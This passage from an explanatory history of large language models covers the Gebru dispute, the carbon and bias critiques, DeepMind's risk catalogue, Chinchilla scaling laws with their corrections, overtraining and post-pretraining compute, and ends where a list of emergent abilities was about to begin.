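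But companies may announce a model long after they build it. DeepMind's paper on Gopher gives the training dates as November and December 2020, six to seven months after GPT-3's publication. The estimate was therefore about right for when a rival could build such a model, though customers had to wait much longer to buy one. Participants had hoped for shared norms by then, but the first joint recommendations did not come until June 2022, after all nine announcements.

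Ganguli and colleagues said developers were rushing to build large language models for money, scientific interest and prestige. The scaling laws had made such a model a safer investment, and having one advertised the company to recruits and customers. GPT-3's training text was mostly English, which gave some developers another reason to build a strong model in Chinese or Korean.

### Universities fall behind

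In 2012 a graduate student trained AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the boom in neural networks, on a desktop machine with two GPUs for a few thousand dollars. Training GPT-3 cost several million dollars. Ganguli and colleagues found that the computation used in large AI experiments had grown more than 300,000-fold in about a decade, while universities' share of those experiments had fallen sharply. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that companies built 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021.

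In early 2022, the largest language models that were free to download had between 6 and 20 billion parameters. Academics who wanted to study larger ones usually had to rent them through a company's API. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that governments pay for computing clusters for researchers. They pointed out that physicists had spent $5 billion building the Large Hadron Collider, hundreds of times the cost of a model like GPT-3. They conceded that having more builders would make it harder to coordinate on safety, but thought the number of companies building models was growing anyway.

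The gap has not closed. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 found that companies produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024. The companies' lead also affects research on the models' harms, because many of the people best placed to examine the largest models work for the companies that sell them.

### Two names for the same models

The phrase "large language model" is older than GPT-3. In 2007 a Google team published *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, about systems that counted how often sequences of up to five words occurred in as much as two trillion words of text. By early 2021 the phrase covered models of widely different sizes. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) listed 12 "recent large language models", from DistilBERT, with 66 million parameters, to Google's Switch-C, with 1.57 trillion.

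The phrase reached the general press in December 2020 because of the dispute over that paper. Fortune (2020) explained that companies made these models by "sifting through huge libraries of text". In February 2021 the workshop's organisers used the term in the title of their summary. Four months later, *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), in Wired, still referred to "so-called large language models" and gave GPT-3 as the most famous example. The term was common among researchers by early 2021, but most other people learned it after ChatGPT appeared.

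In August 2021 more than 100 researchers, most of them at Stanford, proposed another name, "foundation model", in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021). They defined it as a model trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. They thought that "language model" was too narrow, because developers were training similar models on images and other data, and that "pretrained model" described a technique without conveying its importance. They also wanted the name to draw attention to the risk that thousands of products built on one model would all inherit its faults.

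Critics thought the name oversold the models. At a Stanford workshop that month, Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, called them "castles in the air" because their language had no grounding in the physical world. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis also doubted that anything so unreliable could be a foundation for AI. Others suspected the name was branding, since Stanford had just opened a Center for Research on Foundation Models. The Stanford group replied that the word described the models' role, not their quality, and that they had avoided "foundational" for this reason. Their reply is partly persuasive, because businesses did build on these models whether or not they were sound, but readers who haven't seen the explanation may well take the word as praise.

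The term "foundation model" entered American policy in 2023, when an executive order on AI set rules for "dual-use foundation models". The European Union's AI Act instead uses "general-purpose AI models". In everyday speech, "large language model" became the more common term, even though the leading models now also process images and sound.

### Gebru's departure from Google

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team and was known for research showing that facial recognition worked worse on women and people of colour. In 2020 she wrote a survey of the risks of large language models with several others, including Emily Bender, who had co-written the octopus argument about meaning. They submitted the survey to a conference.

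In late November, according to Simonite, Google executive Megan Kacholia told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru's manager read her a list of objections that he was not allowed to send her. The objections were that the paper treated its subjects "casually" and was too bleak, but the list included no specific edits. On 1 December Gebru offered to take her name off if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and set up a more transparent process for future work. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once she had prepared her team. She also emailed a mailing list for women at Google's main AI laboratory, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and urging colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody acted on them.

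Kacholia rejected the conditions the next day and wrote that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects". She also cited the message to the mailing list as conduct unfit for a Google manager.

Google said that Gebru resigned, while Gebru said that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, gave the company's account in an email to staff, which appears in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that Google required two weeks to review a paper, but that the team had shared this one a day before its deadline and submitted it without waiting for feedback. He added that the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. In her own email, Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30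 researchers. She said that in two months, the staff had only asked for updates.

Both sides agree that Gebru set conditions for staying. But she had offered to leave later, on a date to be settled, and Google ended her employment at once, so "resigned" leaves out the company's part. Dean's description of the review also met with doubts inside Google. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) quotes Nicolas Le Roux, a researcher in Google's Montreal office, as saying that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive material but "never for the quality of the literature review". The draft had 128 references and mentioned some of the work that Dean said it had ignored.

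More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people signed a protest letter. Dean later apologised for how he had handled the departure, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, and Google changed some of its personnel policies. In February 2021 it also fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, for taking confidential documents. Mitchell had used a script to collect notes on alleged discrimination from her work email. The published paper names four authors, including Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

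### Energy

In March 2021, Bender and colleagues published a paper asking researchers to weigh the downsides of a larger model before building it, beginning with its energy use. They did not call for a ban. They cited a University of Massachusetts estimate that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They also asked who would be harmed, noting that people in the Maldives may lose their country to rising seas, though nobody was building large models in their language, Dhivehi.

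The 284-tonne figure was far too high. It was for a neural architecture search, in which software tries out many model designs to find a good one. The Massachusetts team had assumed that Google trained a full-size model at each step, when it had used small test models, and this mistake alone made the estimate 18.7 times too high. Google's chips and data centre were also about five times as efficient as the team had assumed. Patterson and colleagues, who included Dean, put the true figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. The search also has to be done only once. Training the resulting model emitted only 2.4 kilograms, according to *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* (Patterson, 2022).

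Google published this correction in April 2021, four months after Dean had faulted the draft for ignoring research on efficiency. Someone outside the company could not have looked it up. The same paper also contained the first detailed estimate for GPT-3:

10,000 GPUs × 0.33 kW × 14.8 days × 24 hours × 1.10 ≈ 1,290 MWh

The factor of 1.10 covers cooling and other overheads. The total from unrounded figures was 1,287 MWh. At the US average of 0.429 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, that produces 552 tonnes, about as much as three round trips by a full passenger jet between San Francisco and New York. The correction invalidated the critics' example, but their concern remained because GPT-3's emissions were almost twice the mistaken estimate.

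In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), Patterson and other Google researchers calculated that better model designs, chips, data centres and locations could cut the carbon emissions from training a translation model of 2017 quality by a factor of 747 in four years. They predicted that total emissions from training would fall if the whole industry adopted these practices.

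That calculation assumes that the task stayed the same, but developers changed it. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, estimated the energy used to train 234 AI models and found that it grew exponentially between 2012 and 2025, despite more efficient hardware. They estimated that training GPT-4 used 32.8 GWh, about 25 times as much as GPT-3, and produced about 15,000 tonnes of emissions, including those from manufacturing the hardware. These figures are rough because developers disclose little. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that companies still have not published the full energy use or emissions of several recent leading models.

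Using the models now matters more for energy use than training any one of them. Data centres, including those unrelated to AI, used 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025, and the International Energy Agency expects them to use about 3 per cent by 2030. According to Enlit World, the agency found that electricity demand from AI-focused centres grew by 50 per cent in 2025, even though the energy needed for each AI task had been falling at least tenfold a year. The critics were right that efficiency alone would not keep total energy use down, although their main example was wrong.

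### Text that nobody has read

Bender and colleagues argued that a model trained on most of the web does not reflect most of humanity, although developers often assumed it would. Many people have no internet access. GPT-2's training pages came from links on Reddit, where 67 per cent of American users were men and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. Women made up at most 15 per cent of Wikipedia's editors. Filtering then removed more people's writing. For GPT-3, OpenAI kept web pages that resembled its preferred collections, and nobody measured whose writing this removed. Google's C4 dataset excluded every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words. Most were sexual, and some are words that gay and transgender people use about themselves.

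"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned of "value-lock". Movements such as Black Lives Matter change how people describe events, but a model keeps the language of the year its developer collected the text, and retraining was too expensive to do often.

Bender and colleagues proposed collecting only as much text as the developer could afford to document. This would have ruled out GPT-3 unless automated analysis counted as documentation, because a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 1,600 years to read as much text as GPT-3 processed in training. Software can do part of the work. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) analysed C4 and found that its word filter disproportionately removed text by and about minorities, as Bender and colleagues had suspected. They could do this only because researchers other than C4's developers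 could recreate and inspect the dataset.

Most leading developers have since become more secretive. In the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a Stanford-led survey, companies averaged 58 points out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. The organisers had changed the questions, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Since August 2025 European law has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Developers can name the main sources in a summary without revealing what their filters removed. The fear of value-lock is less justified now, since developers release new models every few months and many chatbots can search the web.

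### Measured bias

A model that learns from prejudiced text will tend to reproduce it. Bender and colleagues added that people would publish the output and developers would collect it as training text for the next model. They also doubted that tests could find every bias. Software that scores text for toxicity sometimes gives sentences worse scores just for mentioning a minority, and testers have to know in advance which groups to ask about.

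Before OpenAI published GPT-3, Brown and colleagues had given the model unfinished sentences such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations and compared the probabilities of male and female words. A male word was more likely for 83 per cent of the occupations. If the paper's logarithms are natural, female words were on average about a third as likely as male words, and about an eighth as likely when the sentence described a "competent" detective.

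To test for racial bias, the team had seven sizes of the model complete prompts such as "The Black man was very", then scored the words in the completions as positive or negative. "Black" scored lowest in five of the seven models, and "Asian" scored highest in three. The differences were slightly smaller in the larger models. The team noted that some of the negative words could come from unprejudiced text about subjects like slavery. They also found that "violent" and "terrorism" appeared more often with Islam than with other faiths.

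Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) studied that last result in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-3 complete "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the completions involved violence. The prompt resembles the start of a familiar kind of joke, so an unbiased model would have had an obvious harmless way to continue. Violence was much rarer when they named other religious groups. In a test of analogies, the model matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23 per cent of the time. Opening the prompt with a favourable sentence about Muslims cut the violent completions to as low as 20 per cent, still more than for Christians.

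Whether size makes bias worse depends on the test. Ganguli and colleagues found that the toxicity of generated text rose steadily with model size. They also asked models to predict whether real defendants in Florida would commit another crime, a use they opposed, and compared the answers with those of COMPAS, a program American courts use. COMPAS wrongly predicted new crimes for black defendants 1.92 times as often as for white ones. For the largest language model, with 52 billion parameters, the ratio was 1.5 when the prompt left out race and 2.21 when race was included. The bias grew with size partly because the smaller models were too weak to do the task.

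Dean had complained that the draft ignored research on reducing bias, and later training did remove much of what these tests measured. Today's leading chatbots rarely complete a sentence about Muslims by describing a massacre, but subtler associations have lasted longer. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues tested eight models whose developers had trained them to avoid prejudice. When asked to pair words with groups of people, the models still followed common stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The study shows that a model can pass an obvious test of bias and still fail an indirect one. It does not show how often such associations affect real decisions, such as whom to hire, and the models it tested are no longer the newest.

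### Fluent text taken for meaning

The paper's title comes from its description of a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. Much of this repeats Bender's side of the dispute over whether GPT-3 understood anything, but Bender and colleagues also argued that people automatically make sense of a sentence by imagining who wrote it and what that person meant. Readers therefore find intention in generated text, even though nobody meant anything by it or takes responsibility for its truth.

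Their example was a Palestinian man who posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook in 2017. The site's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The translation was fluent, so the police could not tell from reading it that it was wrong.

"Parrot" is a poor description of today's leading models, which can write and debug programs, but the warning about readers does not depend on it. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists check about 3,000 answers that four popular AI assistants gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of them, most often with the sources. Newer models may do better, but people are less likely to check a system that is usually right. By the end of 2025 courts in many countries had dealt with filings that cited cases invented by a chatbot, often because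 a lawyer had not checked that the cases existed.

Bender and colleagues also worried about wasted effort. They argued that researchers were chasing benchmark scores instead of looking for methods that needed less data or served more languages, and found that about 26 per cent of the papers they sampled from three leading conferences since 2018 cited BERT. Large language models have proved far more useful than this argument implied. The alternatives have not had the same money, so nobody can say what they would have achieved with it.

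### DeepMind's list of risks

On 8 December 2021 DeepMind announced Gopher and published a catalogue of the harms that such models might cause. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) described 21 risks in six areas:

| Area | Example |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | A model works worse for speakers of some languages |
| Information hazards | It reveals private details from its training text |
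| Misinformation | It gives false medical or legal advice |
| Malicious use | It helps someone write code for a cyberattack |
| Human-computer interaction | People trust a chatbot too much because it seems human |
| Automation, access and environment | It replaces workers or uses a great deal of energy |

Most of these risks had already appeared in the work of Bender and colleagues or in the GPT-3 paper, but the catalogue by Weidinger and colleagues was more complete. It listed cyberattacks separately, which OpenAI's analysis of GPT-3 had not done. It also covered conversation more fully, a year before ChatGPT. Weidinger and colleagues expected that people who thought of a chatbot as a person might confide things they would otherwise keep private.

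The catalogue does not estimate how likely or how serious each harm is, so a developer could not use it to decide whether a model was safe enough to release. DeepMind itself tested Gopher for toxicity and bias but gave the public no access to the model, so most other researchers could not check the results.

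## March 2022: The finding that large models had been trained on too little text

Most of the large models announced in 2020 and 2021 were trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. Their developers were following the scaling laws of 2020, according to which most of any extra computation should go towards adding parameters. In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that this was a mistake. They calculated that the computation used to train DeepMind's own Gopher would have produced a better model with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. They then trained that model, called Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test.

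### Three ways to find the best size

The team wanted to know which combination of parameters (N) and tokens (D) gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation (C). They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the answer in three ways.

For the first estimate, the researchers trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and recorded the loss throughout. At each of 1,500 amounts of computation, they picked the run with the lowest loss and noted the model's size and the amount of text it had used.

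For the second, they fixed nine computing budgets and trained models of many sizes at each, giving smaller models more text so that the total computation stayed the same. At each budget, the loss fell and then rose as model size increased, because the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest had too little text. The size with the lowest loss was the best for that budget. For the third, they fitted a single formula to the final losses of all these runs.

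| Method | Best model size grows as | Best amount of text grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss across training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Equal-computation curves | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues (2020) | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |

With both exponents at 0.50, a developer with ten times the computation would train a model 3.2 times as large on 3.2 times as much text. The ratio of text to parameters would stay at roughly 20 tokens per parameter at every scale. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on about 0.5. DeepMind estimated that a model as large as GPT-3 should be trained on about 4 trillion tokens.

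### The formula and GPT-3's budget

The fitted formula divides the loss into three parts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word in a text can't be predicted with certainty. A/N^α is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, N, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text, D. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. As N and D grow, the loss therefore approaches 1.69, whereas in the 2020 formulas it approached zero.

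The best split follows from the rule C = 6ND. Replacing D with C/6N leaves the loss as a function of N alone:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

At the minimum, the slope with respect to N is zero, which gives

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At this point, the benefit of 1 per cent more parameters exactly cancels the harm of 1 per cent less text. Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

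If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, and parameters and text should grow together.

GPT-3's training took 3.14 × 10²³ operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so the best model for that budget has about 51 billion parameters and trains on about 1.02 trillion tokens. The published constants give these predictions for the two designs:

| | GPT-3 | Smaller design |
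|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 51 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.02 trillion |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.061 | 0.093 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.251 | 0.178 |
| Predicted loss, including E | 2.00 | 1.96 |

Limited training text added about four times as much to GPT-3's predicted loss as limited size did, so the model could have given up some parameters in exchange for more text. The smaller design would also need less than a third of the computation to process each token once in use. These predictions apply to DeepMind's training text and tokenizer, so they cannot be compared with the losses OpenAI reported for GPT-3.

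### Chinchilla against Gopher

For Gopher's budget of about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, the three methods put the best size between 40 and 70 billion parameters. DeepMind chose the upper end and trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens from the same collection.

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
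| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (high-school reading questions) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions, with 64 examples | 28.2% | 35.5% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, according to the paper's abstract. GPT-3 scored 43.9 on the same test, and guessing would score 25. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, which was more than seven times its size, on most of the tests both models took.

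The comparison does not isolate the effect of the new split, because DeepMind had also improved its training method since Gopher by changing the optimizer, the procedure that turns the loss into parameter adjustments, and storing the parameters more precisely during training. Hoffmann and colleagues found that these changes helped a model with 680 million parameters, but did not measure how much the changes contributed to Chinchilla's scores. Chinchilla was also trained on more than four times as much text, which made it more likely that its training data included some of the test questions. The team had only these two comparable runs at full size, but the result agreed with hundreds of smaller runs. In a separate test at 10²¹ operations, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, close to the size the new method recommended, ended with a lower loss than one with 4.7 billion, the size recommended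 in 2020.

### Why the 2020 advice was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier result mainly to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually, and a model's loss improves noticeably as the rate falls. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule, lasting about 130 billion tokens, for nearly all their runs. When they measured the loss partway through, the learning rate was still high, so the loss was worse than it would have been in a run planned to stop there. This made shorter training look less effective than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues also pointed out that most of the 2020 runs used small models, many with under 100 million parameters, and that the trend curved at larger sizes.

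Later work confirmed that small models were part of the problem but found a different main cause. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the tables that turn tokens into vectors when they counted parameters. In a large model these tables hardly matter, but they can make up most of a small one. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, fitted a formula to the models in DeepMind's study:

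total parameters = N′ + 47,491 × N′^(1/3)

Here N′ is the number of parameters outside the tables. When N′ grows tenfold, from 1 million to 10 million, the total grows only 3.5 times, from 5.7 million to 20.2 million. A researcher who counts only N′ will therefore think the best model size grows much faster than it does.

To test this explanation, Pearce and Song used DeepMind's formula to simulate training runs for models of the sizes studied in 2020, then counted parameters the 2020 way. The best model size appeared to grow with compute as C^0.74 or C^0.78, depending on the constants, close to the 2020 exponent of 0.73. They also trained five tiny models, and got an exponent of 0.74 when they left the embedding tables out of the parameter count and 0.49 when they included them. Changing the learning-rate schedule made little difference.

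In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 result and then corrected one thing at a time, using more than 900 training runs. Kaplan and colleagues had originally measured an exponent of 0.88 and lowered it to 0.73 to allow for inefficient batch sizes, so the reproduction started near 0.88.

| Setup, with each correction added in turn | Exponent for model size |
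|---|---|
| 2020 method | 0.84 |
| Counting the computation of the output layer | 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to training length | 0.57 |
| Batch size and optimizer settings tuned for each size | 0.50 |

The output layer turns the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so ignoring it causes the same kind of error as ignoring the tables. Warmup is the opening stage of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. In the 2020 experiments it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than the best total training length for some of the smallest. Those models needed extra text to finish warmup, which made small models appear to need more text than they did. The last setup in the table matched DeepMind's exponent without any learning-rate decay, so DeepMind was right about the exponent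 but mostly wrong about why the earlier one differed.

### Errors in the published formula

DeepMind's paper was itself inconsistent. For the amount of computation used to train Gopher, its fitted formula gave an optimal size of 40 billion parameters, or about 60 tokens per parameter, three times the ratio used for Chinchilla. DeepMind had not published its data, so to investigate, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 runs from a chart. They read each run's model size and computation from the position of its dot, and its loss from the dot's colour.

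Besiroglu and colleagues found two errors. DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the penalty for limited text by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. The fitting software had also stopped too early, because DeepMind had averaged the errors across runs instead of summing them, and the resulting small values met the software's condition for stopping. One of DeepMind's lead researchers confirmed this. The early stop also explained why the paper gave such a narrow range for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu's team estimated that that precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

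Their corrected formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

"Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt" gives an exponent of 0.51 for model size and a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with DeepMind's other two methods. For GPT-3's computing budget, its formula gives an optimum of 53 billion parameters and 0.99 trillion tokens, close to the 51 billion parameters implied by a simple rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The predicted loss is 2.01 for GPT-3 and 1.99 for the 51-billion-parameter model. Although the difference is only 0.02, the formula implies that a model with 20 tokens per parameter could reach GPT-3's loss with about 40 per cent less computation.

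A second check also supported the ratio. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in DeepMind's paper differed by up to 15 per cent from those implied by its descriptions of the models. Refitting the formula with either set still gave about 20 tokens per parameter. The form of the equation is less certain, because an alternative in *Skaling* (2026) predicted the losses of unseen runs more accurately in most of that paper's tests. It combines the penalties for size and text so that the larger one dominates.

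### Training past the optimum

DeepMind's rule gives the best model for a given amount of training computation, but it doesn't count the computation needed to run the model afterwards. A model with N parameters uses about 2N operations for every token it processes. When a model will have many users, a smaller one that performs as well can therefore need less computation overall, even if it takes more to train.

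By the corrected formula, a model with 25 billion parameters can match the loss of the 51-billion-parameter design if it is trained on 2.76 trillion tokens, or 110 per parameter. Its training takes 32 per cent more computation than the larger model's, but in use it needs about 52 billion fewer operations per token. After it has processed about 1.9 trillion tokens, its total computation, including training, is lower than the larger model's. Smaller models also fit on cheaper hardware and respond faster.

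Developers have gone much further than this example. Meta trained its Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, according to *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026), which is nearly 1,900 per parameter. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, collected the figures for 257 models whose developers had disclosed both numbers:

| Type of model | Median training tokens per parameter |
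|---|---|
| Under 1 billion parameters | 6,800 |
| 1 to 10 billion | 1,040 |
| 10 to 100 billion | 210 |
| Mixture-of-experts, per parameter in use | 1,640 |

These figures leave out models whose developers keep such details secret, including many of the strongest.

A developer has another reason to train a small model for longer if the model will attempt each problem several times. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 20 per cent of the time on each try therefore has an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in eight. A model eight times as large can make only one try with the same computation, so it would have to succeed 83 per cent of the time to do as well.

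Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, built this calculation into DeepMind's formula and fitted it to 106 models. For a fixed budget for running the model, the best model was much smaller than DeepMind's rule recommends and trained on far more text. They then trained such models and confirmed the advantage. All their models had under a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. The method also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, so the benefit holds in practice only when there is a way to identify the right answer, such as a test for computer code.

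### The supply of text

Under DeepMind's rule, the amount of training text needed grows with the square root of computation. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the level that Grok-3 passed in 2025, requires about 900 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. A run with a hundred times more computation would require 180 trillion tokens. Training a model past this optimum takes still more text. Huang and colleagues write that high-quality text, rather than computation, now limits pretraining.

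One response is to use the same text more than once. Huang and colleagues estimated what repetition is worth with a formula in which each pass over the text counts for slightly less than the one before:

effective tokens = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))]

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes, and R* sets how quickly repetition loses value. The team found R* to be about 14.6 for a model with 100 different tokens per parameter. Four passes over the same text are worth about as much as 3.7 times that amount of fresh text, so a developer loses little by repeating the text a few times. If the formula holds for many more passes, repeated text can never be worth more than 15.6 times the original amount. The team tested only up to four passes, with models of under a billion parameters.

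They also modified the transformer to feed the network's final vector for each token back in with the next token. This version needed up to 47 per cent less text to reach the same loss as an ordinary transformer, but took 20 to 27 per cent more computation per training token. A somewhat larger ordinary transformer trained on the same text would have done slightly better for the same computation, so the method is most useful to a developer who is short of text and wants to keep the model small.

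### Computation after pretraining

OpenAI increased the computation used for pretraining about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. It increased the computation another tenfold for GPT-4.5, but soon retired that model. Developers turned instead to reinforcement learning, which trains a pretrained model further on its own scored attempts at problems. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the analysts' newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of improvement came from training done after pretraining, the stage that the scaling laws describe.

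Reinforcement learning began as a small addition to pretraining but can now use more computation. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes programming software, disclosed using more computation on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than went into pretraining the underlying model. This one coding model does not establish the article's broader claim that the same is true at the leading laboratories.

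Reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to use computation. In pretraining, a model is corrected on every token of text, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens to receive a single score. Much of the time in reinforcement learning is also spent generating text, which uses processors less efficiently. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that pretraining achieves 15 to 35 per cent of a chip's maximum speed and reinforcement learning only 5 to 20 per cent. In March 2026, it found that developers spend less than half of their research computing budget on the final training runs of the models they release. DeepMind's rule applies only to the pretraining part of those runs.

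Models trained this way also use more computation to answer a question, because they write out their reasoning first. A model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer uses roughly 40 times as much computation as one that answers immediately. Unlike the computation used for training, this extra computation is needed for every question. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* responds to the argument that this will remain a heavy burden by pointing out that the price of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. It also says the public data on reinforcement learning is too limited to establish how efficiently it scales.

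## 2020 to 2026: Could abilities be forecast from scale?

By 2022 developers could estimate a language model's loss before training it, but the finished models still surprised them. In February of that year Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, including Jared Kaplan and others who had worked on the 2020 scaling laws, argued that performance on a single task can change abruptly while loss improves smoothly, because loss is an average over all text and one task is a tiny part of what a model does. They compared loss to a seasonal average and a particular ability to the weather on one day.

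A forecast of a model's progress may concern its loss, its average score on many benchmarks, its score on one task, or its effects once people use it. Success at forecasting one of these is little evidence that the others can be forecast. Loss is the easiest to forecast. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from smaller training runs, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). In 2026, such predictions remain reliable for pretraining as long as the data and methods stay the same.

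### Jumps in particular abilities

Ganguli and colleagues gave three examples of abrupt improvement. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion version got 8 per cent, and the full model got 80 per cent. On the MMLU exam questions, where guessing scores 25 per cent, DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters stayed below 30 per cent, and the 280-billion model scored 60 per cent. Google's program-writing models hardly improved over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from solving 6 per cent of problems at 68 billion parameters to 13 per cent at 138 billion.

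The jumps in scores on addition and MMLU may look sharper than they were. OpenAI trained no version of GPT-3 between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher series went from 7 to 280 billion. Steady improvement between those sizes would look like a sudden jump on the graph.

The Anthropic team also wanted to show that developers may not know what to test for, so it had its models predict whether Florida defendants would commit another crime. The researchers showed the models 50 labelled cases, then described other defendants by sex, age, charge and criminal record. The largest model, which nobody had trained for the task, was right 63 per cent of the time, close to the 66 per cent of COMPAS, the courts' own program.

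The team warned that criminal-justice data contain errors and biases, and that no algorithm can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. The comparison with COMPAS depends on the measure. With race in the prompt, the model's errors fell more unequally on black and white defendants than COMPAS's did, but it wrongly flagged 30 per cent of black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 45 per cent for COMPAS. The experiment is stronger evidence that a model can have an ability nobody looked for than that abilities arrive suddenly.

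Another of the team's experiments shows that performance on some tasks does improve predictably. The models guessed how people would rate films from 1 to 5, given a few personal details and the person's earlier ratings. The typical error fell steadily with model size, from 1.06 to 0.94. Always guessing a film's average rating gives an error of 0.98, and the best specialised system had reached 0.82. The researchers extended the trend and calculated that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match that system, more than 4,500 times as many as GPT-3. A company could have used that forecast to decide against investing in such a model.

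### Emergent abilities

In June 2022, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave such jumps a name. They called an ability emergent if large models have it and smaller ones do not. On a graph, the score stays near the level of guessing up to some size and then climbs well above it. Extending the flat part of the line would not have predicted the climb. They collected dozens of cases from published results, including these:

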